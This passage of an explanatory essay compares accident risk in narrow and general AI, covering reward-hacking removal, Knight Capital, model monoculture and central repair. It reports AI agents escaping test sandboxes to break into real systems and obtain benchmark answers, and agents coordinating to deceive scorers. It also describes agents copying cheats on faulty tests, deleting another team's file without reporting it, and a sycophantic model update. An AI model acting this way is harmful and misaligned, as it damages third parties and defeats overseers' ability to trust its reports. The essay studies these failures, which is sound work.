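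A developer can also prepare during training to remove an unwanted behaviour afterwards. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) describes a way to remove reward hacking that works even with an unreliable detector. When the detector flags an attempt as cheating, training on that attempt changes only a separate set of added weights, which the developer deletes after training. In models with between 135 million and 8 billion weights, this reduced or eliminated the cheating, and the models kept their improvement on the real task. By contrast, penalising the flagged attempts taught the models to cheat in ways the detector missed. The method removes a behaviour that the detector can at least partly recognise, but leaves the model's general abilities in place.

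The most thorough option is to keep the unwanted material out of pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on text without hazardous biology. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on other subjects. They also resisted learning the missing material during 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of it. But they could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt, so a filtered model that can search the web may recover what its developers left out.

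Unlearning and filtering both start from a list of subjects to remove. A model without hazardous biology can still discuss drug doses, tax and divorce, because nobody put those on the list. To build a model that can do only its task, developers would need to filter out everything else. If the task depends on simpler skills from other areas, Michaud and colleagues' puzzle suggests that the model might then fail to learn the task at all.

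## What sets the size of an accident

People may consider a narrow system safe, even though it can fail in unfamiliar conditions or when someone gives it the wrong job, because they expect its failures to do limited harm. This is reasonable for a spam filter, but mainly because a spam filter controls very little. Other programs with a single job control power stations, aircraft or billions of dollars in share trades.

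In the formula for accident risk, *h* is the average harm per failure. If harm builds up while a fault continues, *h* depends on three quantities. Let *v* be the harm per minute, *t* the number of minutes before someone or something stops the system, and *M* the most harm the system could do with everything it controls. The harm from one failure is then roughly

*v* × *t*, up to a maximum of *M*.

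The range of tasks a system can do affects the size of an accident only if it changes one of the three quantities in this formula. A slow system can still do great harm if nobody stops it. The UK visa software worked at the pace of an office, but it went on flagging tests for three years. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX was dangerous because it was fast, and could start again seconds after the pilots had countered it. When harm happens all at once, as with a missile launch, only *M* matters.

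### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, an order-routing program lost the US stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million. The program's only job was to split customers' orders into smaller ones where necessary and send them to the exchanges. It followed rules that programmers had written and learned nothing from data.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the loss to a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left in the software. In 2005, programmers moved the code that counted how many shares the router had already traded for each order, and didn't test whether the old function still worked. In July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on the old function.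 When orders that used the switch arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started the old function, which could no longer detect when an order was complete and so kept trading.

The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of trading while the price moved by more than 10 per cent, so other investors got better or worse prices than they would have otherwise.

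The staff had several chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The main tool for monitoring risk needed someone to watch it, but it didn't display the limits that person was meant to enforce, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. As the losses grew, staff tried to find the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, and the same fault then occurred on those servers too.

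The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted positions were collecting, but it hadn't connected this limit to anything that could halt the router. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at the limit would have acted within about a second. If the loss had stayed in proportion to the positions, it would have been about $140,000. The estimate is rough because the positions may not have grown steadily, but it suggests the missing stop made the accident thousands of times larger.

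Knight had reviewed its controls the year before. According to the SEC, the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That question was easy to ask about a router that did only one thing. When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, one of its officials said that brokers must ask of every component "what would happen if the component malfunctions". Engineers ask the same question in a failure modes and effects analysis.

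### A false alarm in 1980

An error in some systems that can only display a warning could, at worst, lead to nuclear war. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's timeline includes the Soviet false alarm of 1983. The computer scientist Alan Borning described a similar, well-documented American case from 1980 in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987).

In the early hours of 3 June 1980, screens at the US Strategic Air Command, which controlled the country's bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and eighteen seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews started their engines on the duty controller's orders, and a command aircraft in Hawaii took off. But NORAD, which ran the warning system, had no sign of an attack, and officers concluded that the alarm was false. Another false alarm followed three days later.

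Engineers traced the fault to a single chip in a communications computer. To show that the line was working, the computer constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with a zero in the space for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, other digits appeared in that space. Like Knight's router, the computer was not a learned system.

The false alarm did little harm because people had to decide whether to launch missiles, and they could check the warning against evidence that didn't pass through the faulty computer. The reviewers in the UK visa case seem to have started from the software's result instead. A human check is much more useful when the person has independent evidence and enough time to use it. The officers in 1980 had only minutes, since a missile from a nearby submarine could have arrived in perhaps ten to fifteen. Knight's staff had 45 minutes but no quick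 way to see where the trades were coming from.

Near misses like this one are little reason for comfort, because historians can study them only because someone caught the error, and there are too few to estimate how often someone would fail to catch it.

The two cases are well known because the stakes were so high, so they don't show that narrow systems usually fail badly. Most failures of single-task software are probably trivial. But a learned system with one task could do as much damage as Knight's router did if it had the same authority and no automatic stop.

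### Arguments about catastrophe

Several writers argue that narrow AI could contribute to harm far worse than a trading loss. Some of their scenarios are accidents and others are misuse, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the other.

An AI system that pursues no goals of its own could still cause an accident. A country might put a single program in charge of an essential service, such as its electricity grid, because one controller is more efficient than many. A bug could then cut off everyone at once. This danger is easy to foresee, and engineers and regulators already know how to demand backups, but those advantages may not prevent an accident. Knight's regulator also foresaw the danger of erroneous orders and had a rule in force requiring controls against them, and Knight believed that it complied.

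Someone could misuse a narrow system by training it to manipulate voters or officials. The task suits narrow training well because it is fairly self-contained and data on what persuades people are plentiful and stay useful, since human psychology changes slowly. These features also help make a narrow task easy to test, so they don't distinguish safe tasks from dangerous ones.

*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an opinion piece on the AI news site Transformer, gives biological weapons as its main example. A malicious expert would need only a model with strong biological abilities. This is a serious concern, but it is misuse rather than an accident, and the piece accepts that losing control of AI depends on general intelligence. It also mentions suicides to which the flattering behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-4o may have contributed. Those would count as accidents, but GPT-4o is a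 general-purpose model, so they are weak evidence about narrow ones.

Andrew Critch and David Krueger take a more abstract approach in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). They call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would change the world at least as much as humanity has and humanity couldn't stop it. A system could meet this definition without being generally intelligent. In the formula, nothing limits *t*, so the harm continues until it reaches *M*. The paper includes cases where developers don't realise what they have built, which would be accidents, and cases where someone releases such a system on purpose, which would be misuse.

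The definition shows that breadth and unstoppability are different properties, but it can't show that a narrow system could be unstoppable. People would try many ways to stop it, and resisting them all seems to require broad ability. The most plausible exception is a system that copies itself faster than people can remove it, as computer worms do with only a few techniques.

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and co-authors raised another possibility, that narrow agents could collude. An agent that only orders supplies and another that only approves payments may each be easy to contain, but together they can spend money without a person's agreement. If nobody intended this, the result would be an accident. There is some evidence that simple learners can coordinate. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and co-authors trained pricing programs in a simulated market, where each program only set one firm's prices. The programs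 learned to keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages, though this outcome is far less serious than a catastrophe.

| Scenario | Kind | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A bug stops an essential service that one system runs | Accident | No working backup or manual control |
| Someone trains a system to manipulate voters or officials | Misuse | Targets who don't notice or can't resist |
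| An expert uses a biology model to make a weapon | Misuse | A dangerous ability and a person who wants to use it |
| Developers unknowingly release a system that nobody can stop | Accident | A narrow ability that defeats every attempt to stop it |
| Someone releases such a system on purpose | Misuse | The same ability |
| Narrow agents collude | Accident, if nobody intended it | Agents that can influence one another, with nobody checking the group |

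In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) set out what an argument that AI could eliminate humanity still has to show. An initial failure has to have serious effects, spread widely and survive attempts to stop it, and people then have to be unable to recover. Each step needs its own evidence. If each of the four steps had a one in ten chance of happening once the previous one had happened, the whole sequence would have a one in 10,000 chance. These numbers are invented, and the paper deliberately gives no estimate. Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that a system can be hard to control without surpassing people in every field, if it makes important decisions or people use it widely enough.

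The accident scenarios in the table remain speculative. Knight and the false alarm support only their early steps, in which a simple fault causes or nearly causes large effects.

### What generality adds

Knight's router failed badly, but it could fail in only a limited number of ways. It could send too many orders, too few, or orders for the wrong stock or at the wrong price. It could only trade, so an engineer could have worked out *M* from what the router was connected to and how much money Knight could lose.

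This calculation is less reliable for a general agent, which can look for routes to its goal that its designers didn't list. If the obvious route is closed, the agent may find another, which may lead to systems nobody meant to connect it to. The harm it could do then depends partly on its skill, as well as on the access its operators gave it. Two companies disclosed accidents of this kind in July 2026.

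OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI can attack computer systems. OpenAI (2026) says it ran the test in an isolated environment, but that the models reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test's solutions. They also gained access to four accounts on other services. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had notified law enforcement and disclosed the breach five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI then tightened its controls, shut down an unreleased prototype that had taken part, and arranged outside reviews.

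OpenAI describes the models as going to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal". The task was narrow, but the models' abilities and the routes open to them were broad. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the goal somewhat differently. He reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. On either account, the agents were trying to score well on one test. The messages are also better evidence that agents can coordinate without permission than the pricing programs are, although these agents were not narrow.

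After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. In the most serious incident, the affected database held several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs and contacted the organisations a few days later. The two it reached hadn't noticed anything, though the earliest incidents dated from April.

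The break-ins in both disclosures fit the definition of an accident as far as intent goes, since nobody at either company wanted them. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The known harm is modest compared with Knight's loss, but the potential harm was harder to estimate in advance because the affected organisations weren't part of either test.

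Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who read 3,000 of the runs, picked at random, would have had an 88 per cent chance of finding none of the six. The number of uses is known here, which is unusual, but the rate applies only to these tests because the task was to break into computers and both companies had changed their models' usual protections. Anthropic had turned off safeguards that it says would have blocked the behaviour in its released models, and OpenAI had made its models less likely to refuse.

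### A disputed diagnosis

Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what its developers want. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with a company that helped run the tests. The models therefore treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

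A correct network setting would have prevented all three incidents, but it wouldn't have changed how the models reacted to evidence that they were causing real harm. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early in its run that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Only the newest model, an internal research version, stopped when it concluded that its target was real, and Anthropic says even this model went further than it should have.

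Anthropic notes that the pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish this. Later results for OpenAI's models point the other way. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Another AI model simulated everything outside the agent, so the tests affected no real systems, and the institute switched off the filters that normally block such activity. The tests therefore measured what the model attempts rather than what a customer's copy could carry out.

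### Differences among general models

General models also differ greatly in how often they misbehave on ordinary work. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages each model's share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

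| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All of these models are general, so breadth alone can't explain why the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Models from the same developer also differ widely. The differences presumably come from training, so a buyer can reduce this risk a great deal by choosing a different general model. The exact order is less certain, because the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 (1.2 to 7.8 per cent) overlaps with the figures for several models near it in the table. But uncertainty of this kind is too small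 to close the gap between the highest and lowest rates. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

A cheating rate measures how often an agent cheats, but not how much damage it does when it cheats. Suppose one agent cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs and does $1 million of damage each time, while another cheats in 62.8 per cent of runs and does $1,000 of damage each time. The expected damage is $8,000 per run for the first agent and $628 for the second. The first agent cheats less often but is more dangerous, because its owner has connected it to systems where it can do more damage. People may also give more access to an agent with a good record, so a lower failure rate could lead to larger accidents.

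Gray Swan's test didn't include any single-purpose systems, so it can't show whether they would have done better. Many of them couldn't have cheated in these ways, but they couldn't have done the tasks either.

### Narrow permissions for a general agent

If harm depends on what a system controls, giving a general model only the permissions its task needs (the principle of least privilege) is a strong answer to the worry about generality. An agent that can only read one folder and write one report can't trade shares, however capable it is. Operators can also limit how fast a general model acts, require a person's approval for irreversible actions, and install an automatic stop of the kind Knight lacked.

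But permissions work only if they are enforced, and a capable agent may find a flaw in the enforcement. OpenAI had restricted its models' network access to one internal service for installing software, but the restriction failed. A limit that would easily contain a weak program may not contain a system that can discover flaws its operators don't know about, so limits have to improve as agents become more capable.

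People also have to set the permissions correctly. Anthropic's models reached the internet through a connection that was already open, though neither Anthropic nor its partner knew it was. The instructions had set no limits on where the models could look, and Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions about which systems were out of bounds might have prevented the incidents. Such instructions are easy to add, but they rely on the model following them, so they are a weaker safeguard than a closed connection.

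Even correct permissions leave room for harm, because an agent needs some access to be useful. Faisal describes one of Gray Swan's scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several software teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. An agent with this job must be able to delete files, but a simple permission can't distinguish the files people still need from the rest. A rule that could would have to contain much of the judgement the operator wanted the agent to provide.

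Other people's systems may also extend an agent's reach. In one of the Anthropic incidents, software the model had published ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company the model had no information about. A list of the agent's permissions would not have included that company.

Limited ability can still prevent an accident when someone sets the permissions wrongly. A chess program on Anthropic's misconfigured machines would have had the same open connection but would not have used it. However, limited ability only protects against harms that the system is unable to cause. Knight's router could only trade, but it could still ruin the company that way.

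## One model in many uses

Permissions and automatic stops limit the harm from a single failure. Total harm also depends on how many times people use the system.

If a system has a failure rate of *p* per use and is used *N* times, the expected number of failures is *p* × *N*. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The table applies both formulas to two invented systems.

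| | General model | Narrow tool |
|---|---|---|
| Serious failures per use | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Uses per day | 1 billion | 10,000 |
| Expected failures per day | 100 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a day | Almost 100% | 63% |

The general model is 1,000 times safer per use, yet it fails 100 times as often in total. A billion uses a day is realistic, since ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users in mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). The failure rates are made up, because incident records don't show how often each system was used, which is needed to calculate real rates.

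### Comparing the same work

The comparison in the table is biased against the general model, which does 100,000 times as much work as the narrow tool. Handling a billion uses a day would take 100,000 copies or variants of the narrow tool, which together would fail 100,000 times a day. The general model fails one-thousandth as often for the same work.

However, much of that work might not happen without the general model. People ask a chatbot things they would never have bought a specialised tool to answer. Let *s* be the share of the general model's uses that replace a use of a narrow tool. The general model then lowers the total number of failures only if

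*s* > *p*(general) / *p*(narrow).

With the figures in the table, *s* only has to exceed 0.1 per cent. If the general model were just twice as safe per use, more than half of its uses would have to replace a narrow tool. If the narrow tool were safer, no value of *s* would be enough. The calculation treats all failures as equally harmful and ignores harm that the new uses prevent, such as when someone gets good medical advice at night. Even so, it shows that large exposure alone doesn't make a general model the worse choice. The model's failure rate on the tasks it takes over matters most, and the table assumes that rate.

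### Failures too rare for tests

Developers would struggle to detect a failure rate of one in 10 million before release. By the rule of three, they would need about 30 million tests without a failure to be confident that the rate was no higher.

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes past ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has a newer model write the next reply. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it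 had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual figure was 35.2.

Simulating conversations is useful for detecting common misbehaviour, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10 per cent.

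Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question may get a safe answer thousands of times and a harmful one once. For each test question, they estimate the probability of a harmful answer, usually by calculating the probability that the model assigns to one specific harmful answer, so they don't have to wait for it to appear.

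Most of the risk comes from a few questions, and the riskiest question in a large set is usually worse than the riskiest in a small one. Suppose only one question in *n* has a probability of at least *Q*(*n*) of getting a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues found that −log *Q*(*n*) tends to shrink by the same proportion each time *n* grows tenfold. They fitted this pattern to the ten riskiest test questions and extended it to larger numbers of questions.

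For example, suppose *Q*(100) is one in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and *Q*(1,000) is one in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in questions, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 questions and 1.8 for 100,000. The riskiest question in 100,000 would then get a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, compared with once in 10,000 for the riskiest of the 1,000 tested.

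To find the risk of a whole deployment, they combine the separate probabilities:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

This is the earlier formula for at least one failure, but with a different *p* for each question.

In the main test, researchers asked Claude models for instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of sizes they tried, 72 per cent were. The forecasts were too low, the more dangerous kind of error, 34 per cent of the time. These requests are misuse, but the method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off, behaviours that are closer to accidents.

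A factor of ten is a wide margin, but an estimate that rough is much better than none. The bigger problem is that Jones and colleagues checked the method only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, while going from 1,000 questions to a billion is a factor of a million. They also assumed that the questions in use would resemble the test questions, which is often untrue. And a developer has to decide which behaviour to look for before measuring its probability. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) later reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20 by deliberately making a model less safe, sampling its answers and correcting for the change.

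### A hundred hospitals

Sharing a model also affects which failures happen together. Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to warn staff about sepsis, and the software fails on 1 per cent of days at each hospital. The hospitals could each use an independent model or all use the same one.

| | 100 independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average hospitals with a failure per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without any failure | 37% | 99% |
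| Chance that ten or more fail on the same day | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail on the same day | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 1% |

The average number of failures is the same, and the shared model gives more days on which no hospital has a failure. If the harm from each failure adds up, expected harm is the same too. But hospitals often rely on one another, such as by taking each other's patients in an emergency, and they can't do this if all of them are affected at once. If harm grew with the square of the number of hospitals affected, the shared model would do about 50 times as much harm on average.

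Real models are never fully independent, and even a small common cause removes most of the protection. Suppose one in ten failures comes from something that affects every hospital, such as a change in how laboratories report blood tests. All 100 models would then fail together on about one day in 1,000, which is far closer to the shared model's one in 100 than to the 10⁻²⁰⁰ for fully independent models.

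Correlated failure depends on how many users share a component, so a narrow product with a large market share can have the same problem as a general model. The first version of Epic's sepsis model did one job, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Waymo's cars all run software from the same company, which is why Waymo had to recall its whole fleet. A general model can extend the problem across different kinds of work, so that one fault affects a hospital, a bank and a court at the same time.

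### Algorithmic monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They compare this to farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop if the plants are all alike. They show that monoculture can do damage even without such a shock.

Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own assessor or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the second person on the same list, so a mistake in the list can affect both firms. If the second firm uses its own assessor, it gets a fresh opinion. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm prefers it, even though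 both would be better off if neither used it, because its accuracy doesn't make up for the lost second opinion.

The size of this loss is disputed. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in similar markets. Firms in these models compete for candidates, whereas hospitals don't compete for correct diagnoses. The models are still a useful warning that users can be worse off overall when they all adopt an algorithm that is better for each of them individually.

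Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure shared errors by dividing the rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. A result of 1 means sharing makes no difference. For two hospitals that share a model and each fail 1 per cent of the time, the result is 0.01 / 0.0001, or 100.

In experiments, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Sharing a base model had mixed effects, which surprised the researchers. The effects depended heavily on how they adapted the model. The systems' failures overlapped more when the researchers kept the base model fixed and trained only a simple final layer than when they fine-tuned the whole model. Specialised products can inherit faults from a common base, but these results suggest that the overlap depends partly on how much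 of the base model each company changes. The base models were CLIP and RoBERTa, both much smaller than current ones.

### Shared mistakes across language models

Using models from several companies may not avoid monoculture, because the models can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

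Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same two sets of questions and allowed for the difficulty of each question and the appeal of each answer. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard, and the analysis will miss the monoculture. They could not determine which explanation was right for the first set, which covers the best-known commercial models.

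For accident prevention, the raw agreement is often the more useful number. A hospital that uses a second model to check the first needs to know how often both will make the same mistake, whatever the reason. The reason matters when the hospital decides how to respond. Switching suppliers may help if both models share a blind spot, but not if any system would get the case wrong.

The same difficulty arises in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event will lead every forecaster, human or not, to make errors.

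Copies of one model add even less. If *N* forecasters have equally reliable estimates and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, they are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between agents that ran on the same model, so ten of them were worth only about 1.4. In its simulated market, ten honest agents were right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than the 70.2 per cent of a single agent working alone.

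Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed pairs of models' answers to open-ended questions together, as a computer compresses a file. Answers that compress well together have a lot of structure in common, and models that gave such answers also tended to share wrong answers on unrelated tests. When groups of five models chosen for diversity answered by majority vote, they gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The improvement is real but much smaller than it would be if the models failed independently.

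### The sycophancy update

In April 2025, one training mistake reached every user of ChatGPT's main model within two days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter people, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's first post about the update put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million.

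The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. It did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. A larger trial of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped, because it would have measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery.

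OpenAI began the release on a Thursday and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI acknowledges risks to users' mental health but does not say how many people were harmed, so the case is better evidence about exposure than about accidents. If those 500 million people had been spread evenly across 100 chatbots with separately trained models, the same mistake by one company would have reached 5 million of them.

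### Cheating that spreads between agents

The hospitals in the earlier example fail together because they share a component. AI agents that work in teams can also influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating, for instance by writing code that detects the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report that the test was wrong. When working alone, 7 per cent of agents running on the model GPT-5.6 Luna cheated.

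Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier work, in which an automatic check marked each program as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The apparent permission was part of the cause, since telling lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests made 30 of 68 cheat.

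Rejecting cheats only partly stopped other agents from copying them. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left it in the record, 34 per cent of the agents that saw it still cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 per cent. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. When an honest agent gave a warning before the system had accepted a cheat, 20 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 82 per cent when the warning came after the record showed the cheat as accepted.

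Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw accepted cheats in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary work.

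The result is still a serious problem for the exposure calculation, which treats *p* as a fixed property of the model. If ten agents each have a 7 per cent chance of cheating on their own, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52 per cent. If the system accepts one agent's cheating, *p* for the other nine may rise from 7 per cent to over 90. A developer who tests agents one at a time would measure only the 7 per cent rate.

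### Repairing a shared model

Defenders of shared models can reply that one repair also reaches everyone. OpenAI made its first correction to GPT-4o within days, and users didn't have to do anything. If 100,000 companies each made a narrow tool, each would have to find and fix its own faults, and some would do this badly. The errors in Arkansas's care formula, for example, remained until a lawsuit exposed them.

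Heavy use also makes rare failures easier to find. If a model is used a billion times a day, a failure that happens once in 10 million uses occurs 100 times a day. In a tool with 10,000 uses a day, it would occur about once in 1,000 days, and the developer might dismiss it as a fluke. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to detect unknown kinds of misbehaviour from the way users respond. This should work well when users notice that something is wrong, but less well for failures that please them or that they can't recognise, such as a plausible but wrong dose.

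Central repair has limits. A developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, and a company that has fine-tuned an older version may be left with that version's faults. A bad repair also reaches everyone as quickly as a good one. The sycophancy update, for example, was meant as an improvement. Central repair isn't unique to general models either, since Waymo can change the software in all its taxis.

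How quickly failures accumulate matters most, because a repair can't undo harm that has already happened. If the general model in the first example developed its fault overnight and the developer took four days to repair it, the model would cause about 400 serious failures. The narrow tool, at one failure a day, would take 13 months to cause as many, though it could still do more harm in the end if nobody was watching it.

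## Keeping AI narrow as a way to lower risk

Some people prefer specialised systems partly because a fault in a widely shared model can do a lot of harm before anyone repairs it. Researchers have proposed several ways to rely on specialised systems, and lawmakers have begun to write different rules for narrow and general AI. They don't all mean the same thing by "narrow", so their proposals depend on different assumptions.

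### Services instead of one general AI

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI systems could together do almost anything without anyone building a single system that can do it all. He calls this model comprehensive AI services. When people need a new task done, services that specialise in AI development build a system for it, guided by human goals and by predictions of what people would approve of. Some of these systems may be agents, but no agent has to run the whole collection.

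Drexler limits each service's task but not its knowledge. Translation is one of his examples. To put "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big" into French, a translator has to work out which object was too big, because the French pronoun depends on it. That takes some knowledge of trophies and suitcases. A translation service could know a lot about the world and still only translate, especially if its operators restrict the information and resources it receives.

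This fits the evidence that broad training can make a system more robust and that some narrow skills are hard to learn alone. However, it drops the assumption that the system can do only its task, so safety depends on the restrictions around each service. Drexler also warns that services could help people build dangerous agents or addictive products, and says researchers need to study when a group of services might start to behave like an agent.

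Companies have since used one general model to run many services instead. Customers see a translator, a tutor and a coding assistant as separate products, but all three may share the same faults because they run on the same model.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

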